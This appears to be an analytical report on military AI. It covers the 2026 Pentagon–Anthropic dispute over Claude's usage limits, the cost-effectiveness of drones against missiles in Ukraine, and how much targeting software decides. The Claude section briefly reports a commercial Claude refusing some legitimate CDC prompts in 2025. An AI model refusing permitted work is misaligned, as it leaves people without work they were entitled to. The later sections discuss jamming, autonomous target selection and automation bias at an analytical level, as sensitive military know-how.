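In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, fought over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its software. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

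American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a company that accepts all lawful uses also accepts autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved. A model like Claude is unlikely to steer a 12-kilogram munition, which has little room for computing equipment. It could more plausibly help plan attacks or assign targets to a large group of drones.

Anthropic's main argument, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made to the Pentagon, was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

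The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and commanders, not a company, should decide how to use a weapon within the law. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. The Pentagon saw this as giving a company a veto in the middle of an operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts for AI services. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a commentary for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may decline the government's business but that reserving control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

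Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, but they disagreed over whether Anthropic was free to refuse. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might treat Claude as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without the restrictions. Changing suppliers also takes time, and the Pentagon later gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. A restriction could therefore cause serious problems if it came up during a war, even if it caused little trouble during negotiations.

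### The designation and the courts

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", using a power that Congress created mainly to keep compromised technology out of sensitive military systems. He made the designation under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute.

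In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system. She found no evidence that Anthropic could do this, because it cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The government dropped most of its claim about hidden access and relied instead on a lack of "trust". Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She noted that Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

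The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, under the other law. Its 2–1 majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the Pentagon's needs during a war than to one company's financial losses (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

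The judges were partly considering different dangers. Lin's findings are strong evidence that Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model. But a model can also refuse a task because of its training, without any action by the company. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, before Anthropic and its partners corrected the problem. The Pentagon can test a model for such refusals before using it, though no test will cover every situation in a war.

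The rulings leave Anthropic free to do other business with military contractors, but the Pentagon can still exclude it from sensitive systems. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed several earlier panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

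### What NSPM-11 requires of contractors

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, turns the Pentagon's position into a general policy. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. The agencies must also ensure that companies cannot significantly change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

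The White House memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to this policy. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the policy to become specific contract requirements.

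NSPM-11 doesn't mention Anthropic or expressly prohibit usage limits. A remote off switch would clearly break the policy. It is less clear whether a clause that only forbids certain uses would break it, because the company may have no technical means of enforcing the clause, as Lin found with Claude. But the company could still sue or end the contract, and an agency might regard that as the power to prevent use.

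The memorandum's definition of AI is broad enough to cover the software that steers an uncrewed ship or recognises a target. Saronic, Anduril and HII may therefore have to show that they can't disable their own products after delivery. They would still need a way to send urgent repairs, and the government would need to approve each significant change. If an agency had to drop a subcontractor that supplied a ship's navigation software, a one-year exception might not be long enough to install a replacement and test it at sea.

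## How much strike capacity does the money buy?

A low price per weapon doesn't guarantee a low price per target, because many cheap weapons never arrive and others miss. The basic measure is the expected cost of destroying one target:

**price of one weapon ÷ (chance of arriving × chance of hitting × chance of destroying)**

Each chance applies only to weapons that got through the previous step. If a $10,000 drone arrives half the time, hits half the time when it arrives, and destroys half of what it hits, one drone in eight destroys its target. Each destroyed target therefore costs $80,000 on average.

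### A cheap drone against an expensive missile

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* applies part of this calculation to Russian weapons, using Ukrainian air force reports from September 2022 to December 2024. About 10 percent of Shahed-type drones reached their targets. Each drone cost $35,000, so Russia paid roughly $350,000 per target struck. The Kh-22, a heavy cruise missile launched from bombers, reached its target 94.6 percent of the time and cost around $1 million per target struck.

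CSIS stopped at arrival, so the last two chances in this table are assumed values.

| | Shahed-type drone | Kh-22 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $35,000 | About $1 million |
| Chance of arriving | 10% | 94.6% |
| Chance of hitting (assumed) | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of destroying (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Overall chance | 4% | 68% |
| Cost per target destroyed | $875,000 | $1.47 million |
| Targets destroyed per $1 billion | About 1,140 | About 680 |

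The 80 percent figure is plausible for the drone. Welsch (2026) counted 571 drones that got past Ukraine's defences in June 2026 and 485 objects struck (*Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*), a ratio of 85 percent, up from 72 percent in May. The chances of destroying the target are guesses that assume a solid building and warheads of about 50 and 1,000 kilograms.

On these numbers, the drone is about 40 percent cheaper per target. But if the share of drones arriving falls from 10 to 5 percent, the cost per target doubles to $1.75 million and the missile becomes cheaper. The break-even point is just under 6 percent, but it depends on the drone's price, which is uncertain. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives a price of $50,000 to $70,000. At $70,000, the missile is cheaper whenever fewer than 12 percent of the drones arrive.

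Arrival rates have varied this much in practice. Ukraine intercepted 98 percent of long-range drones in February 2025 but only 80 percent that October, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish Welsch's newsletter. The share that got through therefore rose from 2 to 20 percent. With the other values unchanged, the cost per target would have dropped from about $4.4 million to $440,000 in eight months.

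The same applies to missiles. In June 2026 Ukraine intercepted 79 percent of cruise missiles, and at that rate $1 million missiles would cost about $6.6 million per target. But from September to November Ukraine stopped only 8 percent of ballistic missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

A commander who wants to be confident of destroying a target must also spend more than the average cost per target destroyed. Sending 25 of the drones in the table, enough to destroy one target on average, gives only a 64 percent chance of destroying it. A 90 percent chance takes about 56 drones or two missiles, and either costs roughly $2 million, so the drone's cost advantage almost disappears at that level of confidence.

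### How many drones get through?

The monthly rates below come from Ukrainian air force data. Welsch (2026) reports the July rate in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. The Armed Forces of Ukraine (2026) report the October 2026 rate in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, and Owl Insight (2026) reports the November rate in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*.

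| Month | Share intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 87% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| October 2025 | 80% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| November 2025 | 84% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| December 2025 | 81% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| January 2026 | 83% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 87% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| March 2026 | 90% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
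| April 2026 | 89% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | 91.5% | Welsch |
| June 2026 | 90.1% | Welsch |
| July 2026 | 86.8% | Welsch |
| October 2026 | 75%, Shahed types only | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| November 2026 | 82%, night attacks | Owl Insight |

The air force reports on its own performance, so it has a reason to overstate it. Decoys probably distort the interception rate more. Russia mixes its Shaheds with unarmed drones that cost $2,000 to $3,000, and these decoys make up 35 to 40 percent of large raids, according to Frontliner. Shooting one down raises the interception rate without preventing much damage.

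The October figure leaves out decoys. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists nearly 2,300 more Shahed-type and decoy drones for that month than the armed forces counted, presumably because it includes the decoys. Adding them would raise October's rate to at most 82 percent, the same as November's. Much of the apparent recovery between the two months may therefore be due to a difference in counting.

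Decoys also change the cost of each drone that gets through. Suppose Russia launches 100 drones, 38 of them decoys at $2,500 each, and ten real Shaheds get through. The raid costs about $2.3 million, or $230,000 per arrival instead of $350,000. In its *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, the Institute for Science and International Security calculated hit rates with and without decoys. The highest daily rates that month were 45 percent for all drones launched and 72.5 percent for strike drones alone.

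### What the Lancet videos leave out

The fullest record of the use of the Lancet, Russia's main loitering munition, comes from LostArmour, a website that Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* (2024) calls pro-Russian. LostArmour had recorded 2,806 uses by January 2025. www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) reports 738 targets destroyed, 1,444 damaged and 417 strikes with no recorded outcome, which leaves 207 misses.

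The 77 percent success rate includes strikes that only damaged their targets. Only 26 percent of the recorded Lancets destroyed a target, so at roughly $35,000 per Lancet, Russia paid about $133,000 for each target destroyed. Most of the targets were howitzers and self-propelled guns. Oryx (2022) notes in an early list that the 3- to 5-kilogram warhead doesn't always destroy a target even with a direct hit.

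Both rates are probably too high, because Russian units publish their successes far more readily than their failures. A Lancet that crashes or loses its link on the way may leave no footage worth uploading. Josh Brooks, a former US Marine who comments on combat footage, says that when a video ends before the damage is visible, the strike has usually failed. Oryx did find misses and hits on obvious decoys among the Russian uploads, so some failures are published.

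Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Ukraine shot down 719 Lancets in September 2026 and 809 in October (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September*, 2026). That two-month total is more than half of all the Lancet uses LostArmour had recorded by January 2025. Ukraine may be exaggerating, and Russia may now fire many more Lancets, so the two datasets can't be combined to give a true success rate. But if Russia lost one unrecorded Lancet for each one LostArmour recorded, the cost per target destroyed would double to about $266,000.

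Even that could be a good price. In a study summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Study shows drones the cheapest, most effective in battle against Russian invasion*, an analyst named Dacenko valued an average armoured vehicle at $750,000. Dacenko found that drones were the cheapest way to destroy a single vehicle and the Javelin, a shoulder-fired missile, the most expensive, but warned that drones' effectiveness varies considerably with the situation. If the HX-2's implied price of €63,000 is right, Germany's reported minimum hit rate of 25 percent would mean about €250,000 per hit.

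### A $40 million ship against a destroyer

The US Navy's new medium USVs cost about $40 million each before weapons. Press reports describe a four-cell launcher, which would put the cost of the ship at about $10 million per missile carried. The newest Arleigh Burke destroyers cost roughly $2.7 billion each and have 96 launch cells, or about $28 million per cell. Carrying 96 missiles would take 24 of the medium USVs, which would cost about $960 million in total.

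The $40 million excludes the launcher, the missiles, shore crews, satellite links and upkeep. The destroyer would be cheaper per cell only if these added more than about $72 million per vessel. The destroyer's price also excludes missiles, along with decades of maintenance and the pay of some 300 sailors.

A bigger difficulty is that the ships do different jobs. A destroyer has a powerful radar, shoots down aircraft and missiles, hunts submarines and protects other ships. Many of its cells hold defensive missiles. If half do, the cost per strike missile rises to $56 million, but the navy gets air defence for the same money. A medium USV with four Tomahawks needs other forces to find its targets and, in dangerous waters, to protect it.

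Losing vessels also raises the cost of each missile fired. If an enemy sinks one USV in ten on each voyage, after it has fired all four missiles, the lost hulls add $1 million per missile. If the enemy sinks half of the USVs, the losses add $5 million per missile. These figures are higher if the vessels sink before firing. For a destroyer, the same one-in-ten risk would add $2.8 million per missile and endanger the crew. In practice, a destroyer's defences should make that risk smaller, and a navy might send an uncrewed vessel somewhere it would never send a destroyer.

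Explosive boats fit the original formula better. Sutton estimates that Ukraine lost about ten for each success. At the early Sea Baby's price of around $230,000, each success cost about $2.3 million, which is very cheap against a warship but poor value against a patrol boat.

### The defender's costs

CSIS puts the price of a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor at more than $3 million and that of a missile for the smaller NASAMS system at slightly over $1 million. A popular comparison sets these prices against that of a $35,000 drone, which makes firing either missile at one look very wasteful. Phenomenal World (2026) questions this comparison because estimates of the drone's price are unscientific.

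A more basic problem is that the defender should be comparing the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. Suppose a drone that gets through has a 40 percent chance of destroying a $10 million transformer. Stopping it saves $4 million on average, which is more than the Patriot missile costs.

The main constraint on defending against drones is the number of interceptors. CSIS reported monthly production of 48 PAC-3 missiles for Patriot and 137 AIM-9X missiles, which NASAMS can fire. Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds in October 2026. Every Patriot missile that Ukraine uses on a drone is unavailable against a ballistic missile, which few other weapons can stop.

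Ukraine therefore relies on machine guns, jamming and, increasingly, small interceptor drones. Interceptors made about a third of the kills in early 2026, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and succeeds one time in three (both assumed), each kill costs an average of $9,000, about a quarter of the price of a Shahed.

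Russia answered with jet-powered Shaheds, which fly at around 400 kilometres per hour. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. At the end of August, Ukraine had only a few hundred interceptor drones able to catch the newest models and needed thousands, according to an official cited in Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026).

In October, 34 percent of the jets got through, compared with 11 percent of the propeller-driven drones, so a jet could cost three times as much and be equally good value. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by the last week of November Ukraine was stopping 77 percent of jets and 91 percent of other drones, which means 23 percent and 9 percent got through. The jets' advantage had shrunk, though one week isn't much evidence.

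### Where numbers stop helping

Buying more of a weapon adds no strike capacity against targets beyond its range. The drones in the Pentagon's second contest flew 15 kilometres. LUCAS is based on a target drone that can fly less than a third of the way from Guam to Taiwan.

Small warheads also limit how much strike capacity the money buys. By CSIS's figures, Russia pays about $7,000 per kilogram of explosive delivered by a Shahed and about $1,000 per kilogram delivered by a Kh-22. A 50-kilogram warhead can wreck a transformer or a parked aircraft, but ten of them may do little to a bridge that a single large missile would bring down. Defenders can also make small warheads less effective with metal mesh and cages, as Grey Dynamics' *Lancet 3* describes.

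The calculation for 56 drones assumed that each one succeeds or fails independently, but drones with the same receiver tend to fail together when an enemy learns to jam it. Buying more of the same model then adds very little. Bad weather can also ground a whole fleet, although its effect in Ukraine has been modest. The British Ministry of Defence thought that worsening weather had reduced Russian launches in October 2025, from about 5,500 to 5,300, according to *Russia Cuts Drone Attacks, But Ukraine Is Still Fighting Off Thousands* (2025).

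A remotely steered munition also needs an operator for the whole flight, and often a second aircraft. According to Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?*, Russian crews use Orlan-10 drones to find targets and can use them to relay the Lancet's control signal. If a team needs an hour for each launch, it can attack only eight targets in an eight-hour shift, even if its depot holds 5,000 munitions. Shaheds that fly to fixed coordinates avoid most of this labour, but they can't chase a moving target.

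### Does cheap mass change campaigns?

CSIS's *Drone Saturation* argues for using drones in large numbers. Russia accepted losses that often exceeded 75 percent because the combined effect of constant attacks mattered more than whether any one drone hit. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* reports that the hit rate later rose from under 10 percent to nearly 20 percent as Russia staggered its launches and overlapped flight paths, which overstretched the defenders.

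A smaller share of drones has usually got through in larger raids, which is the opposite of what should happen if size alone overwhelmed defences. The Institute for Science and International Security found that only 5 percent of drones hit in some very large raids, compared with 40 to 50 percent in raids of 100 to 200 drones. Welsch also found higher interception rates in the biggest attacks. This doesn't disprove the argument that large raids saturate defences, because many of the biggest attacks were aimed at Kyiv, which is unusually well defended. But these findings make it risky to assume that doubling the size of a raid will more than double the damage.

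Analysts also disagree about which side can better afford the contest. Re: Russia (2025) argued that defence was becoming harder to justify economically as the share of drones getting through rose from 8 to 14 percent. *Drone Saturation* judged that Ukraine had kept a favourable cost ratio, although it had used up expensive Western interceptors. Since then, interceptor drones have helped Ukraine and jets have helped Russia, so any such judgement may hold for only a few months.

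Welsch's July figures are the best evidence against relying on drones alone. Russia launched 4,861 drones and 376 missiles at civilian targets that month, and the drones accounted for 28 percent of the destruction, down from about 40 percent in 2025. Welsch measures destruction by the weight of explosive that got through, which undervalues a small warhead that hits a critical transformer. Drones may also have helped some missiles get through by keeping the defenders busy.

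Even very heavy damage hasn't decided the war. UNITED24 Media estimates that Russia spent about $465 million on the weapons it fired in February 2026, while Ukrainians got through the winter with the help of public shelters with heat and power. UNITED24 is a government outlet, so it has a reason to stress resilience. Welsch gives a grimmer account, in which Ukraine has about 12 gigawatts of generating capacity left, compared with 54.5 before 2014, and the minister responsible expects this winter to be worse.

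Ukraine's own campaign is a stronger case for cheap weapons. Welsch has documented more than 1,500 successful Ukrainian strikes since 2023, most of the recent ones by drones, and links them to fuel shortages in Russia and disrupted supplies to Crimea. But he attributes their success to longer range, constant technical improvement and sustained attacks on Russian air defences, not just to the number of drones. His database also leaves out the drones that failed, and there could be many, since Russia claims to have shot down 15,848 in November 2026 alone.

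Russia, too, uses missiles as well as cheap drones. In July it launched 15 percent fewer drones than in June but more missiles than in any earlier month in Welsch's records, which begin in autumn 2022. Welsch thinks drone launches fell mainly because factories were switching to jets.

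## How much of the decision to strike passes to the machine?

An army that fires thousands of munitions can't give each one an operator for its whole flight, so software has to do some of the work. The dispute is about software that chooses what to hit; few people object when software keeps a drone on course. Reports of attacks in which software chose the target are still rare, and outsiders can seldom confirm them.

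### The functions of an attack

A munition sent to hunt rocket launchers has to fly to the right area (navigating), pick out an object on the road (detecting), establish whether it is a launcher or an ordinary truck (classifying) and keep it in view as it moves (tracking). An operator or the software has to decide to attack that particular launcher (choosing). The munition then dives and explodes (releasing force), unless an operator or the software calls off the attack because, say, a bus has pulled up alongside (breaking off).

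Armed forces have automated these functions gradually. A history by CNAS (2021), a research institute in Washington, describes SAGE, an American air-defence network of the Cold War. At first, SAGE's operators ordered the defences to engage, but later the network could send updates directly to the "shooters". American forces eventually fielded weapons that combine all the functions, and most navies now have guns of this kind that can shoot down incoming missiles.

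Software's share of the work varies a great deal among uncrewed weapons:

| Platform | What software does in service | What makers or officials advertise | What outsiders can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium surface vessel | Navigates; detects and tracks other ships | Long missions without an operator | Whether software will suggest targets for its missiles |
| Explosive boat | Holds a course | Telling friend from foe (the 2025 Sea Baby) | How often a boat finishes an attack after losing its link |
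| Anti-radar munition, such as the Harpy | Can perform all seven functions | The same | Whether crews use it without supervision |
| Camera-guided loitering munition | Navigates, tracks a chosen target, steers the final dive | Recognising types of target | Whether any crew lets the software choose |
| Extra-large submarine | Navigates | Launching mines and aircraft | What it may do while out of contact |

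The last column is hard to fill in because the same program can either recommend a target or attack it. After drawing a box around a truck, it might wait for an operator to approve the strike or start the dive without approval. The difference may be a single setting, and a video of the strike wouldn't show how it was configured.

Software is also much better at calling off an attack for some reasons than for others. The Harpy and a similar Taiwanese munition, the Chien Hsiang, automatically abandon a dive and resume circling if the target radar stops transmitting. But they have no camera, so they can't detect an ambulance parked beside the radar.

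### Why communications drive autonomy

A surface vessel has room for satellite antennas and can usually stay in contact with a control station, so a person can look at the target and give the order to fire, even from another continent. If the link fails, the vessel can keep sailing with its launcher locked until someone restores contact. Navies therefore have little need to let a missile-carrying ship choose its own targets, at least until an enemy starts attacking satellites. An explosive boat a few hundred metres from a warship can't wait for a lost link to return, so in this respect it is more like a munition.

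A loitering munition usually has a radio link to a crew on the ground, and the link is most likely to fail near the target. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if the crew is 10 kilometres away and an enemy jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger at the drone. Hills and buildings also block the crew's signal as the drone descends. The operator may therefore lose the picture in the last few seconds, when it would be most useful for spotting bystanders.

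The Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a legal commentary, argues that jamming has pushed drones from remote control towards autonomy and put pressure on commanders who have to apply American policy. But a drone can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which lets its operator keep control until impact. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually by wire. Cables add weight, limit range and can snag, though, so they don't suit a munition that flies 100 kilometres.

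Submerged vehicles have the worst communications. Very low-frequency radio reaches only some tens of metres below the surface and carries little more than short messages, in one direction. Sound travels further, but it carries data slowly and can reveal the sender's position. A submarine has to raise a mast to send video. The owner of an uncrewed submarine must therefore have it come up so that a person can approve the attack, give it a target before it leaves port, or let software choose the target.

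Minelaying, the Orca's first intended mission, leaves part of the decision to people, who choose in advance where the mines go. A modern mine's sensors then determine which ship sets it off, possibly weeks later, with no operator involved. The Department of Defense directive, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, excludes mines. The American platform that spends the longest out of contact may therefore deliver weapons that select their own targets but aren't covered by that policy.

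### Finishing an attack that a person has chosen

Terminal guidance software completes an attack after an operator has chosen the target. The operator marks a truck on the drone's video, and the software finds the truck again in each new image and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues the attack, but the operator can no longer call it off.

Ukraine has adopted this technology quickly. According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, short-range FPV drones began to get it on a large scale in 2025, and aeroplane-shaped drones for targets further behind the front followed in 2026. The American company Auterion alone agreed in 2025 to supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. The Bumblebee, one of the drones the Pentagon is buying from Perennial Autonomy, also uses the technology, according to Transformer's *What you need to know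 about autonomous weapons*.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of software raises the share of successful attacks from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit falls from almost seven to between one and two. This reduces the cost per hit by about 80 percent if the software adds little to the drone's price. Bondar's figures don't come from a controlled trial, and the benefit must depend heavily on how much jamming there is. Transformer reports that such weapons are still less accurate than skilled humans, which is compatible with Bondar's estimate if the humans have a clear signal.

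Lawyers disagree about whether terminal guidance makes a drone an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive classes such a drone as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator selects the target. It treats "lock-on-after-launch" munitions, whose seekers find the target only in flight, the same way. Crews must use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Under the directive, a weapon can therefore be semi-autonomous even if nobody saw the object it locked onto.

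Other definitions focus on the sensor. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, defines autonomous weapons as those that use sensor-based targeting to apply force automatically. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) notes that a broad definition covers anti-radiation missiles, certain anti-armour weapons and many loitering munitions. Supporters of a narrow definition can reply that it makes no sense to treat a drone differently from an artillery shell, since nobody can recall a shell either.

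The comparison with a shell works for short flights but gets worse as flights get longer. Unlike a shell, tracking software can switch targets. If a truck disappears behind a barn and a similar vehicle comes out, the software may follow that vehicle, although nobody chose it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers one kilometre in 36 seconds but takes six minutes to cover ten, and by then the driver could have left or passengers could have climbed in. The time since a person last saw the target is therefore probably a better measure of human control than the label "semi-autonomous", but the directive doesn't limit that time.

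### The 2023 study of loitering munitions

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) is the best baseline for human control over these weapons. It examines 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. Bode and Watts chose weapons from leading producers and newer ones, as well as weapons that had been used in combat. The sample isn't random, and it includes several designs that never entered service. It leaves out the Shahed-136 because so little was known about its software.

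Watts and Bode's dataset, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), separates what software does in flight from what it does in an attack and describes the operator's role. For each weapon, they used manufacturers' brochures, government statements, press reports, other catalogues and social media.

All 24 loitering munitions in the study appeared to have some automated navigation. At least eight were said to have software that recognises targets or objects, but the researchers found references to AI for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. As of 2023, manufacturers presented most of the weapons as needing a person to select or confirm the target, and most as letting the operator abort a strike.

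Bode and Watts nevertheless concluded that automation had already reduced the quality of human control, and that an operator's part in targeting might have become "more nominal than meaningful". They had three main concerns: greater uncertainty about where and when force is used, the use of these weapons against people and in towns, and effects spread over a wide area. Their catalogue of 24 weapons supports the second concern best. The first loitering munitions attacked radars, but 14 of the 24 could carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people.

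Bode and Watts's evidence that control had declined is weaker, because brochures can't show what operators do under fire. Manufacturers may also exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down when diplomats ask. Bode and Watts acknowledge these limits and say they can't know whether armed forces use the autonomous functions. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a later policy paper that cites their study, similarly says that loitering munitions usually operate with human approval but appear able to apply force without it.

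### Reports of software choosing the target

Two cases reported in 2026 left more of the decision to strike to the machine than any in the 2023 catalogue. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report about a Ukrainian test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died, according to the report.

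The source is Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. According to InternetUA, he said the drones switched on a "Terminator" mode at the front line and that piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead soldiers. He inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. This is plausible but not certain, because soldiers on a battlefield die in many other ways. Even if he is right, two deaths from ten drones doesn't suggest a very effective weapon. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) also attributes the account to one senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry.

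The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators said the drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also said the unencrypted data on the drone's computer contained images of the terrain and code showing which types of object the drone had been trained to attack.

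The code is the most important part of this evidence. A drone with a camera, a map and no antenna could just be flying to a fixed point, but a list of target types suggests that software made the final choice. Outsiders have to rely on Ukrainian officials for much of this evidence. The Times reporters photographed computers in two other drones, and their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

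Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and other press reports described the drone as fully autonomous. But a person had apparently chosen the petrol station, and the software was searching for propane tanks when the drone got there. Under the American definition, the tanks at that station might count as a "specific target group" selected by an operator, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it found on the way, it was autonomous.

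The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. It apparently failed in flying rather than in recognising the target. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building, but might also have gone on to blow up the tanks.

According to Meduza, former Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no deaths from these systems. In widely used weapons, the main change since 2023 is still that software finishes attacks on targets that people have chosen.

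### Does a person's approval mean much?

Bode and Watts warned in a 2023 article for the Red Cross's law and policy blog that operators may trust a system's output uncritically, or may not know enough about the situation to doubt it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's advice, and laboratory experiments show that this bias can be strong.

In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw images that contained symbols for enemies or civilians, identified them from memory, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's answers were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision more than half the time in one experiment and about two thirds of the time in the other. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent before the advice to about 50 percent after it, no better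 than guessing. The participants were civilians who had no way to check the robot's record, so trained soldiers might do better.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on a new weapon could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

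A second problem is that an operator supervising many weapons has less time for each. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this on 42 US Navy personnel, who had to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles to urgent new targets. The missiles flew themselves, but with 16 of them the personnel were overloaded by the decisions, did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was happening.

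In a later field exercise, held in 2021 as part of a DARPA project, one person supervised more than 100 flying and driving robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. The supervisor gave orders to groups of robots and left the details to software. Researchers from Oregon State University estimated from body sensors that this person was overloaded only about 3 percent of the time. The exercise suggests that one person can direct 100 machines while making few decisions about each, but it is poor evidence that one person could check 100 targets.

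The clearest wartime example of the decision to strike passing to a machine comes from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles, and its crews, who were trained soldiers and formally in control, had very little time to question this.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that automation bias is worst in the conditions where autonomy is useful, such as when communications fail. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement. The experiments support its concern about bias under uncertainty, but they also suggest that a law requiring someone to press a button would achieve little. The operator also needs enough time, a usable picture of the situation and some evidence that doesn't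 come from the software being checked.

### From approving a target to approving an area

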